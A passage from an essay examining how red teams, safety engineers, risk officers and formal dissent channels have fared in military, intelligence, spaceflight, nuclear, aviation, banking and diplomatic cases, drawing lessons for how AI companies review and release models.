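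From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red's units had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and leave a corridor open for Blue's aircraft. Red could not use chemical weapons, although they were part of its strategy. Later the controllers scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two of four islands because Blue didn't have enough forces to attack them all. Van Riper concluded that the result was fixed in advance, and that the exercise might have been useful training but could not count as a test of the new concepts.

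A month later, the officers in charge gave reporters their side in Kernan and Cash (2002), *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. General William Kernan, whose command ran the event, had chosen Van Riper because he was controversial, and accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position. But he said Van Riper had missed the larger purpose. Because the transport planes were available for only 36 hours, the exercise had no time for Blue to wait for a chemical attack to disperse or to land somewhere else, as it would have done in a real war.

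Kernan also thought the sinking of the fleet was partly an accident of the simulation. Real ships had to use training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. This put the fleet in full view of the shore, when the navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because they kept shooting at simulated civilian traffic.

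These are good reasons to doubt that Red would have won so easily in a real war. Van Riper's report partly answers the point about defences. The software had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when the naval expert discounted every hit from those missiles, only one sunk ship was restored. This recount doesn't address the point about the fleet's location.

The two accounts conflict less than they are reputed to. Kernan admitted to restricting Red and explained why. Putting the ships back was sensible, since it would have been absurd to send home thousands of troops who had gathered for a three-week exercise. Kernan and Van Riper disagree mainly about what anyone could conclude from the rest of the game, and Van Riper has the better argument. Even if there were practical reasons to stop Red from winning, the result isn't evidence that Red would have lost otherwise.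 Yet U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* described the event as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

The military did learn something from Red's attack, contrary to the popular story. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experimental side, said that operational net assessment had obviously failed, because Blue's staff had no idea that Red was about to strike. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and operational net assessment was not one of them. Red's attack therefore probably helped to delay it, although Kernan still called it a great idea.

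Van Riper's dissent was independent and had some influence on what happened next, and Kernan read the report. It failed the fourth test most clearly, because the organisers restricted Red further after Red showed it could win. Kernan expected they could release much of the report. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked.

The same thing could happen when an AI company tests a safeguard. Suppose a red team gets past it on the first day of a five-day test, and the company bans that method so that the team can look for other weaknesses. That is a good use of the remaining time, but the company can't then report that the safeguard held for four days out of five.

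### The review before the bin Laden raid

The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a permanent unit of contrarians, to question assumptions and imagine unlikely scenarios. Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, describes it as an important source of alternative views. Little of its work is public, so outsiders can't say much about what it has changed. The outside review of the evidence before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden is better documented.

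By the spring of 2011, the CIA had found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where it thought bin Laden might be living. A few days before the raid, a red team of terrorism experts looked at the evidence for the first time. They had no part in the search or in planning the raid, as Dawn reported, so they had no stake in the case they were checking. According to the Associated Press (2011), they had more doubts than the CIA's own analysts, mainly because they didn't believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. Their assessment discouraged some policymakers, but President Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

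Several assessments had put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 60 to 80%. Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, put it at about 40%, according to Bob Woodward's reporting, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011). Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* gives the full range as 30 or 40% up to 95%, and notes that Obama found the discussion confusing.

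Jeffrey Friedman told WUSF (2014) that the lowest estimate came from a red team that was sceptical on purpose. The president should have become less confident if the reviewers believed their 40% figure, but not if they were playing a role and would have said 40% about almost any evidence. Even then, their point about the visitors might have been worth considering. A red team could avoid this ambiguity by giving its strongest objections and its sincere probability separately.

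The review passes the first two tests. On the third, Obama's decision to go ahead doesn't show that the review was theatre, because a president could have believed the lowest estimate and still ordered the raid. Suppose the benefit of finding bin Laden was twice the harm of a failed raid. The raid was then worth trying at any probability above one in three, so it was justified at either 40% or 80%. If the benefit only equalled the harm, the threshold was 50%, and the two estimates would have led to opposite decisions. This is another reason for leaders to decide beforehand what would change their minds.

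The fourth test is harder to apply to a review that lasted a few days. The White House did at least allow the review at a very inconvenient time, when delay could have meant losing the target.

### What the cases can't show

The decisions to raid Abbottabad and not to prepare for a Hamas attack looked rather similar to the people making them. In each case, a group assigned to challenge the main view did so, and the leaders heard its doubts but kept their view. If bin Laden had been living elsewhere, books on intelligence would now describe the red team's doubts as the warning that Obama ignored. Only one of the decisions became a famous failure because of how each turned out, which depended on facts that nobody had at the time.

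In hindsight, people also overlook how many warnings come to nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy attacks in 2% of months, and that a good warning unit raises the alarm in 80% of the months before an attack and 10% of the others. The chance of an attack after an alarm is still only 14%, so about six alarms in seven are false. Preparing might well be right at 14%, given the harm an attack would do, but an officer who had sat through several false alarms could reasonably doubt the next one. If the unit raised the alarm every month because its job was to disagree, the chance of an attack after an alarm would be just the usual 2%.

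The September warnings look much clearer now than they could have looked among everything else Israeli intelligence was reading. *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, a preliminary academic analysis of the attack, concludes that Israel had no concrete warning. None of the warnings described here gave a date, so that conclusion can be true even if all the reported warnings are genuine. Evidence is still emerging. The Israeli army published the findings of its own review in February 2025, and the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) said the process of learning lessons had only begun.

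Selection causes a different problem, which would remain even if everyone remembered events perfectly. Disasters lead to inquiries, leaks and memoirs. When a red team persuades a commander to reinforce a border and the enemy doesn't attack, there may be nothing to investigate, and people may conclude that the red team was wrong. Suppose 100 plans each have a fatal flaw, and red teams get 70 of them fixed while the other 30 end in disaster. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that in every case the red team had missed the flaw or failed to persuade anyone. The historian would find the same thing if red teams were useless and all 100 plans had failed.

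Secrecy and self-interested accounts make the sample worse. The Israeli officer, Kernan and Van Riper were all defending their own conduct when they described what happened. The four cases are also famous because they were dramatic, so the share of them in which the red team succeeded doesn't show how often red teams succeed in general. They are better evidence of how a challenge can go wrong, since a single case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible.

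An organisation could get better evidence by tracking how often its own red team's warnings prove correct, as it might track the accuracy of its staff's forecasts. The record would have to include the response to each warning, the false alarms and the flaws that people quietly fixed.

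## Safety engineers and risk officers in other industries

Red teams usually only advise, but some safety engineers and risk officers have formal powers, such as refusing to sign off a design. Spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and banking have relied on such staff for decades. In the best-known failures, engineers or risk staff had usually noticed something wrong, but they lost the argument because they depended on the people they were checking or had to prove the danger to managers who wanted to go ahead. Most of the evidence comes from disasters, as it does for red teams, but one study of American banks also covers banks that did well.

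### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

The afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F (−3°C). They worried that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. That was the lowest temperature on any previous flight, and on that flight soot had blown past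 the first O-ring in two joints.

NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, replied that much more soot had got past on the cold flight. But he couldn't quantify the danger, and said he had been trying to get the necessary data since October.

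Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended to NASA that the launch go ahead.

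Lund later said he had changed his mind because Thiokol's managers couldn't prove that the boosters would fail. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, and the managers didn't notice that night that they were trying to prove the opposite. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that proving the boosters would fail was impossible, since five of the joints held even on the flight that ended in disaster.

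Suppose the evidence had left everyone thinking there was a 10% chance of disaster. A manager who required proof of safety would have stopped the launch, while one who required proof of danger would have gone ahead. An AI company faces the same choice when its tests of a new model are inconclusive. It would do better to decide, before it sees the results, whether someone must prove the model safe to release it or prove it dangerous to stop the release.

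Hardy also said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company effectively had a veto. The commission concluded that Thiokol gave it up to accommodate a major customer. A supplier's wish to please its customer explains much of what happened in the teleconference, though writers on groupthink often cite it.

The argument also never reached the people who could have cancelled the launch. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and didn't mention it to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, when they spoke later that night. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, didn't know that Thiokol had objected, that earlier O-ring damage had led Marshall to impose a formal constraint on launches, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The launch director said after the accident that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the temperature limit.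 That is easier to say in hindsight, but he should have been told about the limit while he could still act on it.

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference held the night before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the head of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall Space Flight Center reported to the director responsible for developing the shuttle's hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

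The safety staff had also missed a fairly obvious trend. The joints had an O-ring problem on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the flights after that. Anyone with the time to put the records together could have spotted this without courage or unusual insight.

### Columbia and independent engineers

NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch 16 days earlier, and the damage let in hot gas as the shuttle returned to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how managers decided that the strike was harmless despite their engineers' concerns. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the inquiries into both Columbia and the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger, heard "echoes" of the earlier accident.

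While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, but the photographs were the evidence they needed. Safety staff did attend the meetings this time, but they mostly went along with the managers' analysis. Investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation because the Challenger inquiry had criticised the previous one so severely. Instead, the board described a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once-robust system.

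One reason was that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for Flight International. Safety staff have little to show for their work in a year without accidents, which makes them easy to cut.

The board recommended taking some decisions away from the people responsible for meeting the schedule. A new technical authority would have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. Spaceflight Now also reported that the authority would decide what counted as an anomaly and have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and that the safety office would have its own funding. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived his own project's launch constraint, as he did six times.

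NASA set up an independent technical authority and later divided its powers among engineering, safety and medical officials outside each project's chain of command. In 2003 it also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which has its own budget and can run its own tests. This matters because Boisjoly and the Columbia engineers both lost arguments for lack of data that someone else controlled. A safety team at an AI company would have the same problem if it didn't have enough computing power to run its own experiments.

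### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the two astronauts should come home in the capsule.

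NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, about how the agency had handled the Starliner flight. According to their report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others thought that forceful people in Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the project, were lobbying for the capsule under the guise of analysis. One said that opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Staff also saw leaders on both sides as "dismissive of dissenting views", according to the investigators' summary, reproduced in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

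Much of the pressure came from within NASA. It wanted two companies able to carry astronauts so that it would never depend on one, and it already had SpaceX. NASA now acknowledges that this goal influenced engineering decisions. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter from the agency's administrator to its staff, reports that witnesses routinely said the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 months of the previous five years, the programme had also been within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time to reopen difficult questions. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the cause.

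Still, the cautious side won the most important argument, though the meetings were often hostile and some people shouted. NASA sent Starliner back empty in September 2024, a decision that embarrassed Boeing and the programme, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. One of Starliner's thrusters failed on the way down, and the investigators concluded that losing one more would have killed anyone aboard. It probably helped the cautious side that SpaceX could bring the crew home. An AI company has a similar advantage if it can keep selling an older model while it investigates a new one.

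After the flight, the programme initially investigated itself. NASA didn't declare a mishap, although the cost was more than a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category, and Isaacman writes that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the decision. NASA put the flight in that category in February 2026, about 20 months after launch. Isaacman was criticising decisions made under an earlier administrator, which is easier than criticising his own, but an independent team had finished the investigation before he took office. As of September 2026, NASA didn't expect to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

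### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. An employee can refuse to agree to a draft document, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against it. The subject can be technical, legal or policy-related, according to an NRC poster for staff.

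Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's directive on differing professional opinions, an objection goes to a small panel of staff who weren't involved in the original decision, and the objector can suggest one of its members. The panel makes a recommendation, a senior manager decides, and the objector can appeal. The procedure guarantees a written answer from someone with authority, but it doesn't let the objector block anything.

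Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use its procedure for filing differing professional opinions. They filed 28 between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year (NRC, 2014). The agency had decided 24 of them, and one objector had withdrawn. In a survey, 15% of staff said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC found this encouraging, but it had nearly 4,000 employees, so 15% would be more than 500 people, about 200 times as many as filed an objection each year.

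The number of decisions doesn't show how many went the objector's way, so it's harder to say how often the procedure changes anything. In one well-known case, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that it should shut down until its owner could show that it would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost the appeal in 2014. A loss doesn't prove that the procedure failed, because the objector may be wrong. An objector can also lose the main argument and still get the agency to improve an analysis or rewrite one of its own procedures. To find out whether the programme works, someone would have to follow each case and judge whether the objection improved the agency's final position.

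There is more evidence on retaliation, but it is weaker than it looks. In 2000, an audit by the agency's inspector general, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found a strong belief among staff that filing an objection would harm their careers, and that some cases had gone on for years. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes a later survey in which people who had filed objections reported poor performance reviews and exclusion from work. The NRC's spokesman replied that not all objections ended badly, citing a division chief who had filed one.

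In a 2018 study of reprisals at the agency, everyone who answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion, Utility Dive reported. There may have been only one respondent, since every question got a response of either 0% or 100%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out this pattern and estimates from the percentages that about nine people had answered in 2013. Even with nine answers, one report of retaliation is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. People who file an objection may also have been in conflict with their managers already.

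Congress later required the NRC to report on what it was doing about the study's recommendations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve both procedures.

The NRC doesn't sell anything or have competitors, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason people fear the consequences of dissent. Managers in any organisation dislike having their decisions reopened, and they usually write the objector's next review.

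### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well and can legally withhold approval. But Boeing pays them, and a refusal can delay an aircraft that customers have already ordered.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how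 often pressure changed a decision. The committee also found that some of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing without passing them on to the FAA, though doing so was the purpose of their role.

The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A Boeing employee who expected this had less reason to risk their career by going to the FAA.

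In 2020 Congress passed a law that prohibited companies from interfering with these employees' work and required a review by a panel of outside experts. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its *Expert Panel Review Report* in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish employees through their salaries or the rankings that determined who would be furloughed. The panel also found that what senior managers believed about the company's safety culture differed from what other employees told it.

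Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove, because a manager can always give another reason for a small raise or a low ranking. A rule against it helps, but giving the manager no say over the employee's pay would help more.

### HBOS

HBOS, a large British bank, nearly collapsed in 2008. Lloyds TSB took it over, and taxpayers put in about £20 billion. Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk until late 2004, when the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. HBOS replaced him with a sales manager who had never run a risk function. In 2009 Moore told a parliamentary committee he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture had got ahead of its controls.

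HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for raising concerns and said his post had been cut in a reorganisation. An investigation by KPMG supported the bank's account, but HBOS had commissioned it, and KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby sat on the board of the Financial Services Authority, the bank's regulator. He resigned as its deputy chairman the day after Moore's evidence became public, while maintaining that the allegations had no merit.

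Listening to Moore might not have saved HBOS, because his main concern was how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from loans to companies, especially in property. *An accident waiting to happen* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) found broader problems. Risk staff had lower status than the divisions that made the loans, and several successive heads of risk had little experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. Even without a threat of dismissal, a head of risk in that position would know that blocking a large loan would harm their career.

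### The study of American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with powerful risk officers did better in the financial crisis. They studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. To measure the strength of each one's risk management before the crisis, they used company filings to answer questions such as:

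- Does it have a chief risk officer, and is that person a senior executive?
- Is the chief risk officer among its five best-paid executives?
- How does the chief risk officer's pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Does an independent director with banking experience sit on the board's risk committee?
- Does that committee meet more often than is typical?

The answers tend to be correlated, so the researchers combined them into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to what the measures have in common. Pay is a sensible measure to include because a company can give anyone an impressive title but is less likely to pay a lot to someone it ignores.

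In 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating performance and better share returns. They also had lower tail risk, meaning that their shares fell less on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was typically followed by lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

This is better evidence than a collection of disasters because the sample includes banks that came through well. But it doesn't prove that the risk officers were responsible. A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Suppose 40 banks have cautious leaders and 40 have bold ones, and that 30 of the cautious banks but only 10 of the bold ones have strong risk officers. Suppose also that 10% of the cautious banks and 50% of the bold ones suffer serious losses,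 whoever their risk officer is. The result would be:

| | Banks | Serious losses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Weak risk officer | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Banks with weak risk officers would fail twice as often, even though the risk officers in this example make no difference at all.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but not the effect of a new chief executive who strengthens risk management and cuts back on risky lending at the same time. The comparison could also make risk officers look less useful than they are, if banks hire powerful ones when they are about to take more risk. A real benefit is plausible, but the study doesn't establish how large it is.

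### What gives a checker power

The cases differ in how much protection the people doing the checking had:

| | Answered to | Power to stop a decision | Resources | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Managers who wanted to keep NASA as a customer | None, though their company could stop the launch | Had asked for more test data for months | None before the launch |
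| NASA's technical authorities after Columbia | Officials outside the project | Control of requirements and waivers | Could call on an engineering centre with its own budget | Congress and an advisory safety panel |
| NRC staff who object | Their usual managers | None, but a senior manager must respond | A panel to study the objection | Congress and an inspector general |
| Boeing's authorised employees | Boeing, though they act for the FAA | Can withhold approval | Boeing pays for their work | The FAA, which can withdraw their authority |
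| HBOS's risk staff | The bank's executives | Little in practice | Set by the bank | A regulator with the bank's chief executive on its board |

One advantage of giving an engineer a veto over a launch is that the launch's supporters have to persuade the engineer, rather than the other way around. But Thiokol had a veto and gave it up under pressure, so a veto's strength depends on how independent its holder is.

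Reporting lines probably matter for the same reason. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. This is another correlation, and again cautious banks may have chosen cautious structures. Reporting to the board also achieves little if the chief executive still sets the risk officer's pay and budget.

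An outside enforcer can protect employees when their employer won't, but only if it is independent of the company. The FAA's managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, and Crosby helped run the body that supervised his bank. An AI company that wanted its safety staff to be able to take their objections elsewhere would need an outside body with the expertise to understand those objections and no reason to want the product released.

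All of these protections have a drawback. Someone who will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has a reason to refuse too often, and colleagues may start looking for ways to bypass that person. One compromise is to let the chief executive overrule a safety veto, but only by giving written reasons to the board and the regulator. The company could still take a risk it thought worthwhile, but nobody at a lower level could make the decision, as Mulloy did, and leave the people in charge to find out afterwards.

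## When challenge procedures legitimise decisions already made

An employee who files a formal objection at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets a written answer but can't block the decision. The procedure can still be useful if the manager who writes the answer is open to persuasion. If no objection could change the decision, the procedure only makes dissent appear to matter.

### Losing an argument and never having one

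A challenge procedure can be genuine even when the dissenters lose, provided that some finding would have changed the decision. Suppose executives would cancel a model's release if reviewers put the chance of serious harm above 5%. The reviewers put it at 2% but still object, and the executives weigh the objection, reject it and release the model. If they would have gone ahead even at 60%, the review was for show. In both cases, an outsider sees only that reviewers objected and the company released the model.

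A review that approves every model can mislead people who rely on it. Suppose an outsider thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe, and that a genuine review would approve 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. Approval from a genuine review should raise the outsider's confidence to 88%. If the review approves everything, confidence should stay at 80%. An outsider who mistakes such a review for a genuine one will be eight percentage points too confident, and may drop other precautions as a result.

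### Departments kept apart from the work

Challenge procedures can end up being just for show without anyone planning it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations have rules and departments with little connection to their daily work partly because the law, the professions and public opinion expect a responsible organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources and helps to fend off claims of negligence, whether or not they work.

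Following the official structure closely would often get in the way of the work, so organisations let their practice diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Decoupled organisations also avoid measuring results, because measurements would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept them at face value.

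Meyer and Rowan expected formal procedures to diverge from actual practice mainly where results are hard to judge, as they are in AI safety. If a model causes no disaster after release, the review may have been good or the model may have been harmless anyway. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. If so, an outsider who learns that an AI company has a red team still knows little about what the team does.

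*Institutionalized Organizations* illustrates its argument with examples and proposes tests, but doesn't report any. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought that people who believe in the official structure often work hard to make things run properly behind it, and they took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall. A safety department created for appearances could still hire people who take the job seriously.

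### Asking without meaning to listen

Sometimes managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider, which organisational psychologists call "pseudo voice". To study its effects, researchers asked 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation whether they had a chance to influence decisions, whether their manager used their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who felt they had a say spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager ignored their input. Those who spoke up less reported more conflict.

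The researchers concluded that employees speak up less and have more conflict when they detect pseudo voice, where managers ask for input they don't intend to use, but their data don't establish this. They asked all the questions at one time, so conflict may have made people go quiet, or people may have felt ignored because they rarely spoke. They also asked whether managers used the input, not whether managers had ever meant to. And because they compared employees who felt ignored with employees who felt heard, the results don't show that asking people and ignoring them is worse than never asking.

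Employees rated how far managers disregarded input at an average of 2.1 on a seven-point scale, and the managers rated themselves at 2.5. The researchers inferred that managers were deceiving employees more often than employees realised. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap is small and near the bottom of the scale, and only 14 managers answered.

Managers have a reason to try pseudo voice, which means asking for opinions they don't intend to consider. Earlier research found that consulting people makes them feel fairly treated and more willing to accept a decision, as long as they believe the manager listened. The deception should work best for a single decision. In a company that reviews a new model every few months, staff would probably notice that their objections never made a difference.

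### George Ball's role in the Vietnam decisions

A group can also neutralise a dissenter by making them welcome. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, called this "the domestication of dissenters" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state.

Ball had opposed the war early, warning President Kennedy in 1961 that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. When Ball expressed doubts under President Johnson, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to make his case from time to time as the war escalated. By Thomson's account, Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and everyone stayed on good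 terms. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Ball believed what he was saying, but his colleagues may have weakened his objections by asking for them, just as the experimenter's request for objections weakened them in Nemeth's management experiment.

The doubters went along with this partly because of what Thomson calls the "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence over the next. Ball earned Johnson's trust by supporting the policy in public, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The White House also used doubters to reassure critics of the war, since they were good at it. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days doing this. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to add a question mark to the title.

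Sometimes a leader wants a real choice and the staff remove it before the leader sees the options. In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked his advisers for as wide a range of options as possible. They agreed on bombing North Vietnam and presented it alongside two options that Thomson considered phony, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away.

Thomson was one insider writing after he had left the government, and he couldn't know what Johnson privately thought of Ball's arguments. Johnson may have considered them seriously and disagreed. Thomson also concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

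### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Ball's role was informal, but a few years later the State Department created the Dissent Channel, an official way for any diplomat to disagree with policy. *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (Gurman, 2011) traces the channel to April 1970, when a group of diplomats wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers to condemn the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Nixon wanted to fire the signers. The department kept them on and established the channel the following year.

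Employees can use the channel to send disagreements about policy to senior officials in confidence. The department must reply, and its rules forbid retaliation, but it doesn't have to do anything else. The chair of the Open Forum, a staff group that promoted new ideas, objected to this at the start, according to Holzer (2023).

Holzer counts 404 messages in the department's retired files. Use has varied a lot between administrations. Diplomats sent 75 messages in President Carter's four years and 84 in the next twelve, under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). They sent one in 2008.

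In 2017, the former diplomat Harry Kopp judged that only a handful of dissent messages had ever affected policy. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) drew on dozens of interviews to describe more than twenty of the messages. One persuaded the State Department to post warning signs on a dangerous highway in Panama. Another, from Geneva, won an exception to a rule against voting for new United Nations spending. A group of junior officers came closest to reversing a major policy when they objected to giving the Khmer Rouge Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. They convinced Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but the department's regional bureau then persuaded him otherwise.

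Kopp also describes an April 1971 message in which diplomats in East Pakistan asked Washington to condemn the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. It had no effect, partly because Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was secretly using Pakistan as a go-between with China. Rogers didn't know this, so the diplomats were sending their arguments to someone who didn't control the decision and couldn't have told them the reasons for it.

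Some dissenters suffered for using the channel. Thomas Boyatt, who ran the office for Cyprus, lost that post within days of criticising Kissinger's policy there in 1974. Five months later he got a reply that only acknowledged his message. Arthur Purcell, a labour specialist in Australia, sent up to a dozen messages in 1977 and got the worst performance rating of his career. A grievance board ruled that the department had penalised him for using the channel, but by then he had retired. But many dissenters later rose to senior positions, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, and Boyatt became an ambassador twice.

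Gurman concludes in The Foreign Service Journal that the Dissent Channel did little to affect foreign policy because it succeeded in quelling dissent in a way the public could support. Offenbach, a historian who reviewed Gurman's research, found this convincing but noted that Gurman cited nothing from Nixon's presidential archives and didn't fully explain Nixon's part in creating the channel. The evidence that the channel quelled dissent is therefore stronger than the evidence that Nixon designed it to do so.

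Defenders reply, as The Foreign Service Journal (2023) puts it, that messages have changed policies, delayed them or influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Outsiders can't check most of the recent examples because the messages are still secret.

How well the channel works also depends on who is in charge. In 1984, a group of staff complained that the secretary of state never saw the messages. Antony Blinken, who became secretary in 2021, said he read and answered every one. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that in 2025 the secretary publicly denied that a message from aid officials in Mexico existed, and that the officials later won an award for it. Some of the 1,061 diplomats who answered a survey by their union, AFSA, said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views (*Trust is Gone*, 2026).

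### What a powerless channel can still do

Dissent can leave a record even when it changes nothing. Time's *Pentagon Papers* described how Ball's memo to Johnson of 1 July 1965 became public six years later with the Pentagon Papers. After that, nobody could claim that the president had not been warned. Leaders who expect such a record to become public may also be more careful.

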